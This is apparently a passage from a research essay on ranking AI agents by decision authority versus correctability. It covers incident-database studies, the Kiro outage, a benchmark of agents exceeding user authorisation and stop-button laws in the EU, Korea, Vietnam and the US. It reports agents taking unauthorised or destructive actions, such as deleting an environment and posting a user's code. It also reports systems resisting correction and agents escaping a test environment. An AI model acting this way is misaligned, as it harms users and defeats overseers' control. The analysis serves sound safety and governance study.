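Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident without access to each other's answers. Using models made it affordable to cover the whole database and left a written reason for each decision. In about 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system (kappa 0.46). In about 60%, they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible (kappa 0.32). These kappa values are well below those in Wang and colleagues' study, although kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases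 fall into one category.

Perez settled some disagreements between the models by personal judgment and the rest by rules fixed in advance. Perez also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. Resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise this to about 86%. A stop could come from a technical cutoff, the company, an infrastructure provider, a court or a government agency, but Perez did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete. This distinction is hard to apply. Perez coded no stop when a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall and the mall took its robots out of service within days, but coded a stop when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and the company suspended its testing programme.

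Technical cutoffs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies made 76, government agencies 58, courts 41 and infrastructure providers 34. A correctability rating based only on technical cutoffs would therefore leave out most of these stops. However, institutions often act too late to prevent the first harm. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes.

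### Why stops rose with autonomy

Systems with more autonomy were stopped more often in Perez's data. Perez called a system agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps and acted on the world with limited supervision, and assistive if it helped a person make a decision. The table divides the incidents by outcome, with the numbers of stops and unused stops calculated from Perez's percentages and totals.

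| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

After accounting for the type of harm, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. One possible reason is that an autonomous vehicle usually has an identifiable operator and a regulator that can take it off the road, while nobody has similar control over a deepfake that people have already copied. Perez leaves open whether the difference is because institutions are more wary of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

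The models agreed less about a system's autonomy than about what had stopped it, so Perez decided the contested cases and reports the trend cautiously. The trend also appeared among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. But most of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, often from vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence about software agents such as the four examples.

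The increase is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding about the lack of time to intervene. A robotaxi may hit someone before anyone can react, and a regulator may then suspend the whole fleet. The suspension comes too late to satisfy *N* + *D* + *H* < *T* for the collision, but it may satisfy the inequality for the next harm.

If nobody stopped a system and no stop was available, Perez recorded what was missing. It was technology in 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, and legal or institutional authority in 501 of 597 cases involving other systems. For example, American courts used COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after critics had documented its errors and racial bias. Someone could have switched it off, but no institution with the authority to order that did so.

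Perez had not included this breakdown in the registered plan, so it is exploratory. The large legal share also depends on a coding rule that treats deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal problem. Someone who thought the main obstacle was that such content is hard to screen automatically would classify many of those cases as technical.

People can sometimes still act when a technology is missing. Perez put the Autopilot crash that killed Joshua Brown in the missing-technology category because the car could not distinguish the white truck from the bright sky, but Brown could have braked.

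In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents in which nobody stopped the system, someone could have done so. That count may be too high, because Perez put many unresolved disagreements in this category. It is still consistent with the experiments in which people supervising a machine missed failures they could have corrected.

The record contains very little evidence of systems resisting correction. Perez found only two cases in 1,213. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Wang and colleagues' count of 42 failed stops is broader, covering any attempt that did not restore human control, such as the stop messages to the OpenClaw agent. Both collections predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so they provide little evidence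 about resistance in the newest agents.

### Failures that never reach a database

The two studies are not independent, because both use the AI Incident Database and share some incidents. They also define autonomy differently. Wang and colleagues placed 35% of their incidents at high autonomy, while Perez classed only 10% as agentic. An agent that waits for approval could be highly autonomous in Wang and colleagues' study but assistive in Perez's, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

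Successful corrections rarely become public, which is a more serious problem for comparing the rankings. If the repository agent breaks a program and a developer restores the old version a minute later, probably nobody will report it. Suppose two kinds of agent each make 1,000 serious mistakes. People undo 95% of the first kind's mistakes and 50% of the second's, and only the mistakes that aren't undone get reported. The database would contain 50 incidents for the first kind and 500 for the second, even though both made the same number of mistakes.

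The same selection affects Perez's 80% figure. The database accepts near misses, but a stop that quietly prevents all harm is less likely to appear in it. In practice, people could therefore be stopping much more than 20% of dangerous failures.

Wang and colleagues suggest recording more about each incident, including the agent's autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result and who suffered the harm. With this information, researchers could grade the same incidents on both rankings. They would still need companies to provide records of failures that people caught in time.

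### The Kiro outage

An outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, shows that an agent can have more authority than the approval rules suggest. In December 2025, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the outage lasted 13 hours.

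Two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes. According to Gizmodo, however, the company treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. That engineer had broader permissions than more junior staff, so Kiro could make the change without approval. The Decoder quoted a senior AWS employee who knew of at least two outages in which engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening.

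Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

These accounts disagree about blame, but both identify the permissions as the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's access. The two-person rule was meant to have a second person check an engineer's decision, but here the agent made the decision and nobody had to check it.

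A reviewer who relied on the written rule would have placed Kiro beside the payments agent, which cannot act without consent. In practice, Kiro could decide as much on its own as the overnight agent could. The outage was easier to correct than the overnight agent's worst failure because AWS restored the service, but customers in that region could not use it in the meantime. To grade such an agent correctly on either ranking, a reviewer would have to test what its credentials allow it to do.

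### How often agents exceed their authority

Incident databases omit the tasks that went well, so they cannot show how often an agent exceeds its authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in an experiment with 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases. For each task, they defined what the user had asked for and which actions would go beyond it. Nothing technically prevented the agent from taking those actions, but it could always finish the task without them.

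The researchers ran four models in three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), at two levels of reasoning effort. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised. In one task, a user asked for help with a programming error and told the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the right solution but also posted the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

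Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another, so the rate depended on the configuration as well as the model. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task.

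In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under a harmless pressure, such as a shortcut that was easier than the permitted route (23.5% of runs), than when the material they read contained malicious instructions (17.6%). They took unauthorised actions in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Direct harm included data loss that was hard to reverse, but the experiment did not test reversibility separately.

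Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues accounted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject of the task. This gives some support to the idea that agents exceed their authority less often when they leave more decisions to people. But the agents chose when to ask, so the questions may not have caused the difference.

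The simulated user was also instructed to refuse every unauthorised action the agent proposed. Real people often approve such actions, as most of Anthropic's testers did, so an approval step with a human reviewer might help less than it did in the experiment.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong and limited each run to five minutes, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. The benchmark also counts only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so it may miss others. A language model judged the runs, and a human reviewer agreed with 97 out of 100 of its decisions about authorisation.

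### What each ranking predicts

The table sets out the predictions that follow from each ranking, with the evidence for or against them.

| Outcome | Ranking by decision authority | Ranking by correctability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often failures start | More often when the agent acts without asking, if a person would have caught the mistake | No direct prediction | Zhang and colleagues found fewer unauthorised actions when agents consulted the user, but did not establish the cause. Incident counts cannot give a rate. |
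| What form they take | Wrong outputs at low authority, wrong actions at high authority | No direct prediction | Wang and colleagues found this pattern across many kinds of failure. |
| How far they spread | Further when the agent takes more steps between human checks | Further when people are slow to notice and halt the failure | Individual cases fit both predictions, but neither incident study measured spread. |
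| Whether people stop them | Less chance to block an action before it takes effect | More likely when someone notices in time and has a working way to halt the system | High autonomy accounted for 54 of 60 cases with no time to intervene. Perez found more stops at high autonomy, but these included suspensions after the first harm. |
| Whether people repair them | No direct prediction, although wrong actions may be harder to undo than wrong outputs | More likely when the earlier state still exists and people can restore it | High autonomy accounted for 20 of 42 failed repairs, only slightly more than expected. Backups decided the outcome in several individual cases. |

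## What laws attach to authority and to stopping

Laws and official frameworks use both rankings. They use decision authority mostly to help settle who is responsible for harm, and they treat correctability mainly as a duty to be able to stop a system.

### Who is responsible when a car drives itself

British law moves responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer or software developer when a car takes over the driving. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the European think tank interface, describes two statutes that do this. Under one of them, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

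The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers criminal offences. If a car speeds or runs a red light in self-driving mode, the law holds the "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, keeps other duties, such as making sure passengers wear seatbelts. They can become responsible for the driving again if the car hands back control with enough warning. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, such as a driverless taxi, the company is responsible for every driving offence.

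Under the 2024 Act, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A driver who has to stay ready to brake, as Joshua Brown did, therefore remains responsible even while the car steers, and the duty to correct the car is a reason to hold that driver liable.

### Carrying the idea over to AI agents

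Soder and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. The levels depend on how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside systems. Under negligence law, people are liable if their failure to take reasonable care harms someone. A court could use an agent's level to judge how much care its user or developer could realistically have taken.

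Under the proposal, users would remain mainly liable at the lowest levels, where they direct the agent, and developers would bear more of the liability at the highest levels. The proposal is less definite about the middle levels. In its summary, responsibility begins to shift at level 3, but in its main text the user is still in charge at that level.

Soder and colleagues suggest that strict liability, which would make a party pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, might be appropriate at level 5. At level 4, whether it is appropriate would depend on whether safeguards such as approval for transactions reduced the risk enough. Developers would then have a financial reason to add more approval steps and other controls to their agents.

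Users might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expected someone else to pay for any harm. British self-driving cars need official authorisation before they go on the road, but AI agents have no equivalent, so users have to take more care in choosing an agent. Soder and colleagues therefore want both users and developers to keep some liability. They acknowledge that there was little evidence about how well the British system works, because self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads when they wrote.

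Under this proposal, the company using the payments agent would probably be liable for most wrong transfers, because its employee approves each one. That is reasonable only if approval gives the employee real control. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A court that asked only whether a person had approved an action could therefore greatly overestimate that person's control. Soder and colleagues partly address this by asking how a reasonable average person would use the system, and by expecting developers to add safeguards where human oversight is likely to be inadequate.

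The proposal also divides those involved into developers and users, which could leave out companies like Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Railway neither built nor used the agent, but its software determined how easily anyone could undo the deletion. A court would have to consider Railway's part separately from the agent's autonomy level.

### Two frameworks that use both rankings

US weapons policy defines autonomy by who selects the targets, but gives some weight to whether an operator can intervene. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive also recognises operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

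An operator's ability to intervene does not change a weapon's classification, but it can change how the weapon is approved. Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from this review, including those that defend a staffed base or ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks and target only objects, such as incoming missiles.

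This classification can produce the same reversal as with the repository agent and the payments agent. A missile launched at a target chosen by an operator can count as semi-autonomous even if nobody can recall it. A ship's defensive gun that picks its own targets counts as autonomous even though its operator can halt it. Halting the gun only prevents further shots, and those already fired can't be undone any more than the missile's strike can.

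In its voluntary 2026 framework for agentic AI, Singapore's IMDA uses both properties to assess risk. It treats an agent's level of autonomy as affecting how likely a failure is, and the reversibility of its actions as affecting how much harm a failure would do. It also suggests requiring human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. An organisation following this advice would use reversibility to decide where to limit an agent's authority. The payments agent would keep its approval step, while the repository agent could still edit files without one.

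### How few rules require a stop

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, even though Perez counted any power to order a halt, any duty to carry one out and any requirement to build in the ability to halt.

Only three of the seven apply to AI systems that are already running: Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, the EU AI Act and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four apply to a service or its use. For example, if a customer modifies a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, a California law requires the provider to revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

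The survey covers rules written specifically for AI, so it understates governments' powers. Perez left out vehicle codes, for instance, although Texas can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe automated vehicle. The US government also used export controls, not an AI law, to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Companies' own policies do not fill the gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI say in their safety frameworks that they may delay or halt the development or release of a dangerous model, but Perez found no commitment to being able to stop a model already in use. Microsoft's policy covers interrupting and rolling back systems in more detail but does not require developers to build in the ability to do either.

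### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act's duties on stopping apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and would probably not cover an ordinary coding assistant like the repository agent. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so greater autonomy can require stronger means of correction.

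Under Article 14, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to monitor it, detect unexpected behaviour and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 14(4)(e) also requires that they be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". Overseers who can reverse an output may still not be able to undo its effects. For example, an overseer might cancel an agent's decision to reject a job applicant after the company has already hired someone else.

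The Act does not define a safe state. Reaching one could require a controlled stop for one agent and an immediate stop for another. Perez points out that what counts as safe also depends on which part of the system someone stops and what they preserve.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* separately requires companies that use high-risk systems to suspend a system's use if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when they follow its instructions. They must then inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority. They must also ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. These requirements should help overseers recognise a failure and give them permission to act on it.

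None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

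Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. This power covers the model's availability on the market, but no public authority can use the stop button required by Article 14.

### Shutdown orders in Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization gives public officials a more direct power. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, service provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

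However, the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies build such a shutdown function, so an agency could ask a company to use a control that the company never had to build. This weakness matters especially for agents, because when no stop was available in Perez's agentic incidents, the reason was usually that the technology was missing.

Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to manage risks and respond to safety accidents, but does not explicitly require a shutdown function. The minister can order a company to end a violation only after an investigation, which would be too slow to stop an agent that is deleting data.

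Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Government agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary. For systems that were already in use when the law took effect, the authorities can act earlier, if they find a risk of serious harm. That power lasts only for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

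### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

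The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One type is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Others include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The bill therefore treats failures of corrigibility as grounds for a stop even if they have not yet caused harm.

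After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test but had escaped its controlled environment, and it is unclear from the bill whether an incident like that would still count as testing.

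The bill had not become law when Perez described it in October 2026. It had two sponsors and was before a House subcommittee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Who decides, on what evidence, and for how long

The table compares the rules for stopping a running system as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who can order or carry out the stop | What triggers it | Status |
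|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people assigned to oversee the system | Their own judgment | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The company using the system | Reason to think it may present a risk | Applies from December 2027 |
| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developers, providers and government agencies | A serious incident | In force |
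| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred | Bill in the US Congress |

These rules name people who may stop a system but do not specify how those people should work together. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the servers running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. A different company may control each one. No law in the survey addresses the servers, processors or power supply, and none provides for a stop in several places at once. The EU Act mainly requires companies to notify one another and does not require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped.

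Legal responsibility can also fall on a company that has little technical control. If a business puts its own brand on a high-risk system, it takes on the provider's duties under the EU AI Act, even if the original developer still runs the model.

Another problem is that much of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in keeping the system running. A business covered by Article 26 monitors a system using the provider's instructions and may have no independent way to discover a risk. California and New York require developers to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to avoid controls. But neither state's law gives the officials who receive these reports the power to stop the model.

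Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see evidence, and letting regulators order infrastructure companies to interrupt an agent when serious harm is imminent. Stop orders would need authentication, and this check should run outside the agent so that the agent cannot decide whether to accept a valid order.

None of the forty instruments establishes who may restart a system or what evidence they would need. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows one way this could work. The government validated the company's fix before access returned, although no AI law required this. Perez proposes that each emergency order expire after a short period unless officials show that it is still necessary. The order would also have to state the conditions for resuming and who could certify that the company had met them.

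## Arguments for and against ranking by correctability

Most of the laws and frameworks described above make some use of both rankings. A stronger view is that a scale of danger should rank agents by correctability alone. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Developers cannot rule out failures before they deploy an agent.
2. Once a failure has begun, the harm depends on whether people can halt the agent and repair the effects.
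3. An agent's decision authority is a poor guide to whether people can do either.
4. A scale meant to track danger should rank agents by what the harm depends on.

If all four are true, such a scale should rank agents by correctability. The first two are close to Collingridge's reasons for preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

### Whether developers can rule out failures

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent could take, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers, and most organisations that deploy agents cannot afford it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that testing cannot anticipate every failure. It describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which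 suggests that some harms appear only in use.

Developers can still estimate how likely a new kind of failure is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for estimating the chance that the next animal an observer sees belongs to a new species. The simplest version, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a developer runs 2,000 test sessions and sees six kinds of failure once each, the estimated chance that the next session contains a new kind is 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

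Checking an ordinary bound on this chance again and again, until it looks low enough, makes an over-optimistic result more likely. Li and colleagues' bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer chooses a tolerance *ε* and an error rate *α*, and stops at a test *T* for which

*P*(*R_T* < *ε*) ≥ 1 − *α*

Here *R_T* is the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than the Good–Turing versions.

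Suppose a developer stops testing once the chance that a session contains a kind of failure not seen in testing is at most 0.1%. If customers then run 50,000 sessions a day, up to about 50 sessions on the first day could contain such a failure. This bound also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones or differ from them in a known way. It limits the number of failures but not the damage they do, so an unseen failure could be a misspelt heading or a deleted database.

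The first premise is therefore sound for agents that take open-ended requests, but not for every machine. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers can set its limits in advance because they know the conditions in which the limits must hold. These limits prevent faults well enough that it hardly matters that a driver could not correct one in time.

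### How much of the harm depends on correction

To separate the causes of harm, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide the expected loss per decision into three factors:

expected loss = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*]

The three quantities are the chance of a failure *F*, the chance that a failure leads to harm *H* at automation level *A*, and the average size of the loss *S* when there is harm.

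In their invented example, a lender's system handles 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If nobody intervenes in 85% of the failures, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, the expected loss falls to $225,000. The model fails equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from people intervening before a failure causes harm.

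This supports the second premise, but it supports approval steps just as well. Srivastava and Sah treat the middle factor as the chance that the system carries out a failed output, and an approver can lower that chance as effectively as a fast stop control. They also assume harm is certain once the system acts on the output, so a backup would have to count as reducing the size of the loss.

The other two factors can matter as much as the middle one. For Knight Capital, Srivastava and Sah calculate that stronger oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to about $45 million. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the figures are not evidence that testing works better, but they show that correction may not matter most.

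*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that act in unfamiliar situations or take irreversible actions. This is an objection to relying on correction as a safeguard, but not to ranking agents by correctability, since an agent that nobody can halt or repair would rank as the most autonomous.

### How poor a guide authority is

The incident records partly support the third premise. Nearly all of Wang and colleagues' cases in which people had no time to intervene involved high-autonomy systems, but these systems accounted for only slightly more failed stops and repairs than expected by chance.

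*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks and other IT systems, gives a design rule that counts against the premise: autonomy makes failures more severe. When they fail, agents that only advise mainly waste time or mislead people, while agents that can change a network may make unsafe changes that staff reverse too late. The rule is qualitative and not based on measurements. The agents described also get permission to change more things as they gain autonomy, so the added severity may come from the permissions rather than the lack of approval.

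Two configurations that Safin and Balta consider practical in regulated work suggest that an agent with less authority can be harder to correct than one with more. One is the "supertool" described earlier, which resembles the payments agent. The other is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It works alone but cannot alter any official record. The supertool is harder to correct than this agent, even though it has less authority.

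An organisation that designs its agents this way gives the most authority to those whose mistakes are easiest to reverse. Zheng and colleagues' two systems at ExxonMobil fit this pattern, since the company lets the data-repair agent act but restricts the oil-field assistant to advice. A ranking by authority would place such an organisation's safest agents among the most autonomous. In a company that grants permissions carelessly, agents like the overnight agent are more typical, and the two rankings mostly agree. How misleading a ranking by authority is therefore depends on how well organisations already manage their agents.

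### Frequency and stakes

The fourth premise is the weakest, because danger also depends on how often failures begin and how serious they are. The argument shows only that if two agents fail equally often and the stakes are similar, the one that is harder for people to correct is more dangerous.

Agents with different authority may not fail equally often. Suppose the repository agent makes 100 bad edits a month, each costing $20 to find and reverse, and the payments agent makes two wrong transfers of $5,000 each. The edits cost $2,000 and the transfers $10,000, which matches a ranking by correctability. If the repository agent made 600 bad edits because nobody reviewed its work, they would cost $12,000 and the order would reverse.

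Srivastava and Sah leave this possibility out of their formula by assuming that the automation level does not affect the failure rate. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail, because highly automated systems may get more thorough testing, or may handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases. They suggest that automation may itself have discouraged testing at Knight Capital.

A supporter of ranking by correctability could reply that approval prevents failures only if the approver checks the request, and that most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. But better-informed reviewers in other experiments stopped most unsafe requests. So who decides still affects how often failures begin, though how much depends on the reviewers.

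### What an assessor can know in advance

An assessor can often learn from an agent's design whether it needs approval. To find out whether people can correct its mistakes, someone usually has to try. Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo procedures and found exceptions that the tools' names would not reveal:

- In Git, the documented way to undo a commit restored the files but lost the markers of a merge that was still in progress.
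- Deleting a database table that an agent had created also erased a row that someone else had added since.
- Reopening a closed browser tab recovered text from a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an unsaved rich-text editor was lost in all three.

They chose these tests to look for weaknesses, so the results do not show how often an undo fails. Public documents may not help an assessor either. Staufer and colleagues found that for many business agents it was unclear whether customers could monitor individual runs. On some platforms, customers can only stop all of their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

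A company can test correction before anything goes wrong, for example by deleting a copy of a database and timing how long staff take to notice and restore it. Authority can also be hard to read from a design. Amazon's Kiro agent, for example, bypassed a two-person approval rule. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, a developer can set an agent to "always" ask a person for input. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* points out that the agent may still continue after a delay if the developer has also set an automatic reply, so what looks like an approval step can give the person only a limited time to veto.

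A related objection is that correctability depends on the deployment and its staff, so one model can have many ranks. The overnight agent might be at level 3 in the illustrative ordering while an engineer is on duty, and at level 5 after the engineer goes home. A safeguard can also fail when a system is put to a new use. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car that relies on an adult to take over and is then used to carry children without an adult. They also imagine a car that stops at the roadside and waits for instructions, a safeguard that fails once the car makes deliveries with nobody inside.

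Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the people who supervise agents need time, training, expertise and the authority to act. A developer can't supply most of these with the product. But an agent's authority also varies between deployments. Safin and Balta note that the same model may be able to change a database in one deployment but only read it in another.

A model therefore has no single rank on either property, but the problem is worse for correctability. A developer can ship an agent with a fixed approval step, but can promise correctability only under certain conditions, such as "restorable within 30 days if the customer keeps separate backups and checks the records every week". A buyer would have to verify those conditions, and do so again when staff or systems change.

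### Harms that a stop or an undo may not reach

Some harms build up without any one moment that would prompt a person to stop the agent. For example, an agent that screens job applicants might slightly underrate one group. Each decision may look reasonable, and the pattern may appear only in a year's statistics. Manheim and Homewood add that feedback can hide errors, as in predictive policing. If software sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction.

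People can't correct failures they haven't noticed, so an agent whose failures stay hidden for a year should rank as hard to correct. The ranking goes wrong if the assessor counts only stop controls and backups. The assessor must also foresee slow harm, which is difficult. Regular reviews of outcomes would help, because without them people would have no occasion to halt the agent. Ranking by who decides is no better here, since software that only recommends candidates can do the same damage.

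Reversing a decision may also fail to repair the harm it caused. If an agent wrongly stops a tenant's benefits, the office can pay the arrears two months later, but by then the tenant may have lost their home. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as by the command it reverses. An assessor who follows this advice would rank the benefits agent as hard to correct, which largely answers the objection for harms of this kind.

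Other wrongs lie in how a decision was made. Safin and Balta cite research by Diebel and colleagues (2025), who found that people considered decisions fully delegated to AI less fair than decisions in which a person took part. Reversing a decision does not answer the complaint that no person considered the case. For complaints like this, who decides matters in itself, and a measure of correctability cannot replace a measure of authority.

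### How people use the power to correct

Passi and Singh argue that people become complacent about agents that usually work. An easy, dependable undo could make people careless in the same way.

Carelessness would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of a good undo. If people can repair a share *r* of the harm, total harm rises only if failures multiply by more than 1/(1 − *r*), which is tenfold when *r* is 90%. However, people who rely on an undo may also check less and notice failures too late to undo them. If that reduced *r* from 90% to 60%, total harm would rise if failures multiplied by more than 2.5.

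Undoing an agent's edits by restoring a whole file may also erase a colleague's later changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a more selective method preserved those changes when the agent and the colleague had edited different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

A more fundamental worry is that the wrong people may hold the controls. A ministry might be able to halt, adjust and retrain its surveillance agent, while the people under surveillance can do nothing. The agent is easy to correct from the ministry's point of view. An intruder who stole an administrator's password could use the same controls.

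This is another reason for a rating to state who can correct the agent. The controls also need to verify who is giving an order, and people affected by an agent need their own way to challenge it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* says that a customer should be able to correct a record without access to an employee's agent console, and that a colleague should be able to dispute a message sent in their name without seeing the original prompt. These measures would not restrain a ministry that wanted to misuse its agent, and neither would an authority scale, because the official whose approval the agent needs may be the one misusing it.

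### Schemes that combine the two properties

Several authors use more than one property, though none of their schemes simply pairs authority with correctability.

Safin and Balta rate an agent's autonomy by Feng and colleagues' five user roles. They rate its agency, meaning what it can perceive and affect, on a separate five-level scale. At agency level 1, an agent works only with material that someone supplies, and at level 3 it can read outside sources. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo. Adding an approval step lowers an agent's autonomy, while saving its changes as drafts can lower its agency from level 5 to level 4.

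Designers can then adjust either property. The designers of the mail-sorting system described earlier considered having an expert approve every email, but as the classifier became more accurate, they dropped that step and had the agent refer only uncertain items to an expert. But reversibility separates only the top two levels of agency, and neither scale covers how soon people would notice a failure. Safin and Balta illustrate the scheme with two public-sector examples and leave testing to future work.

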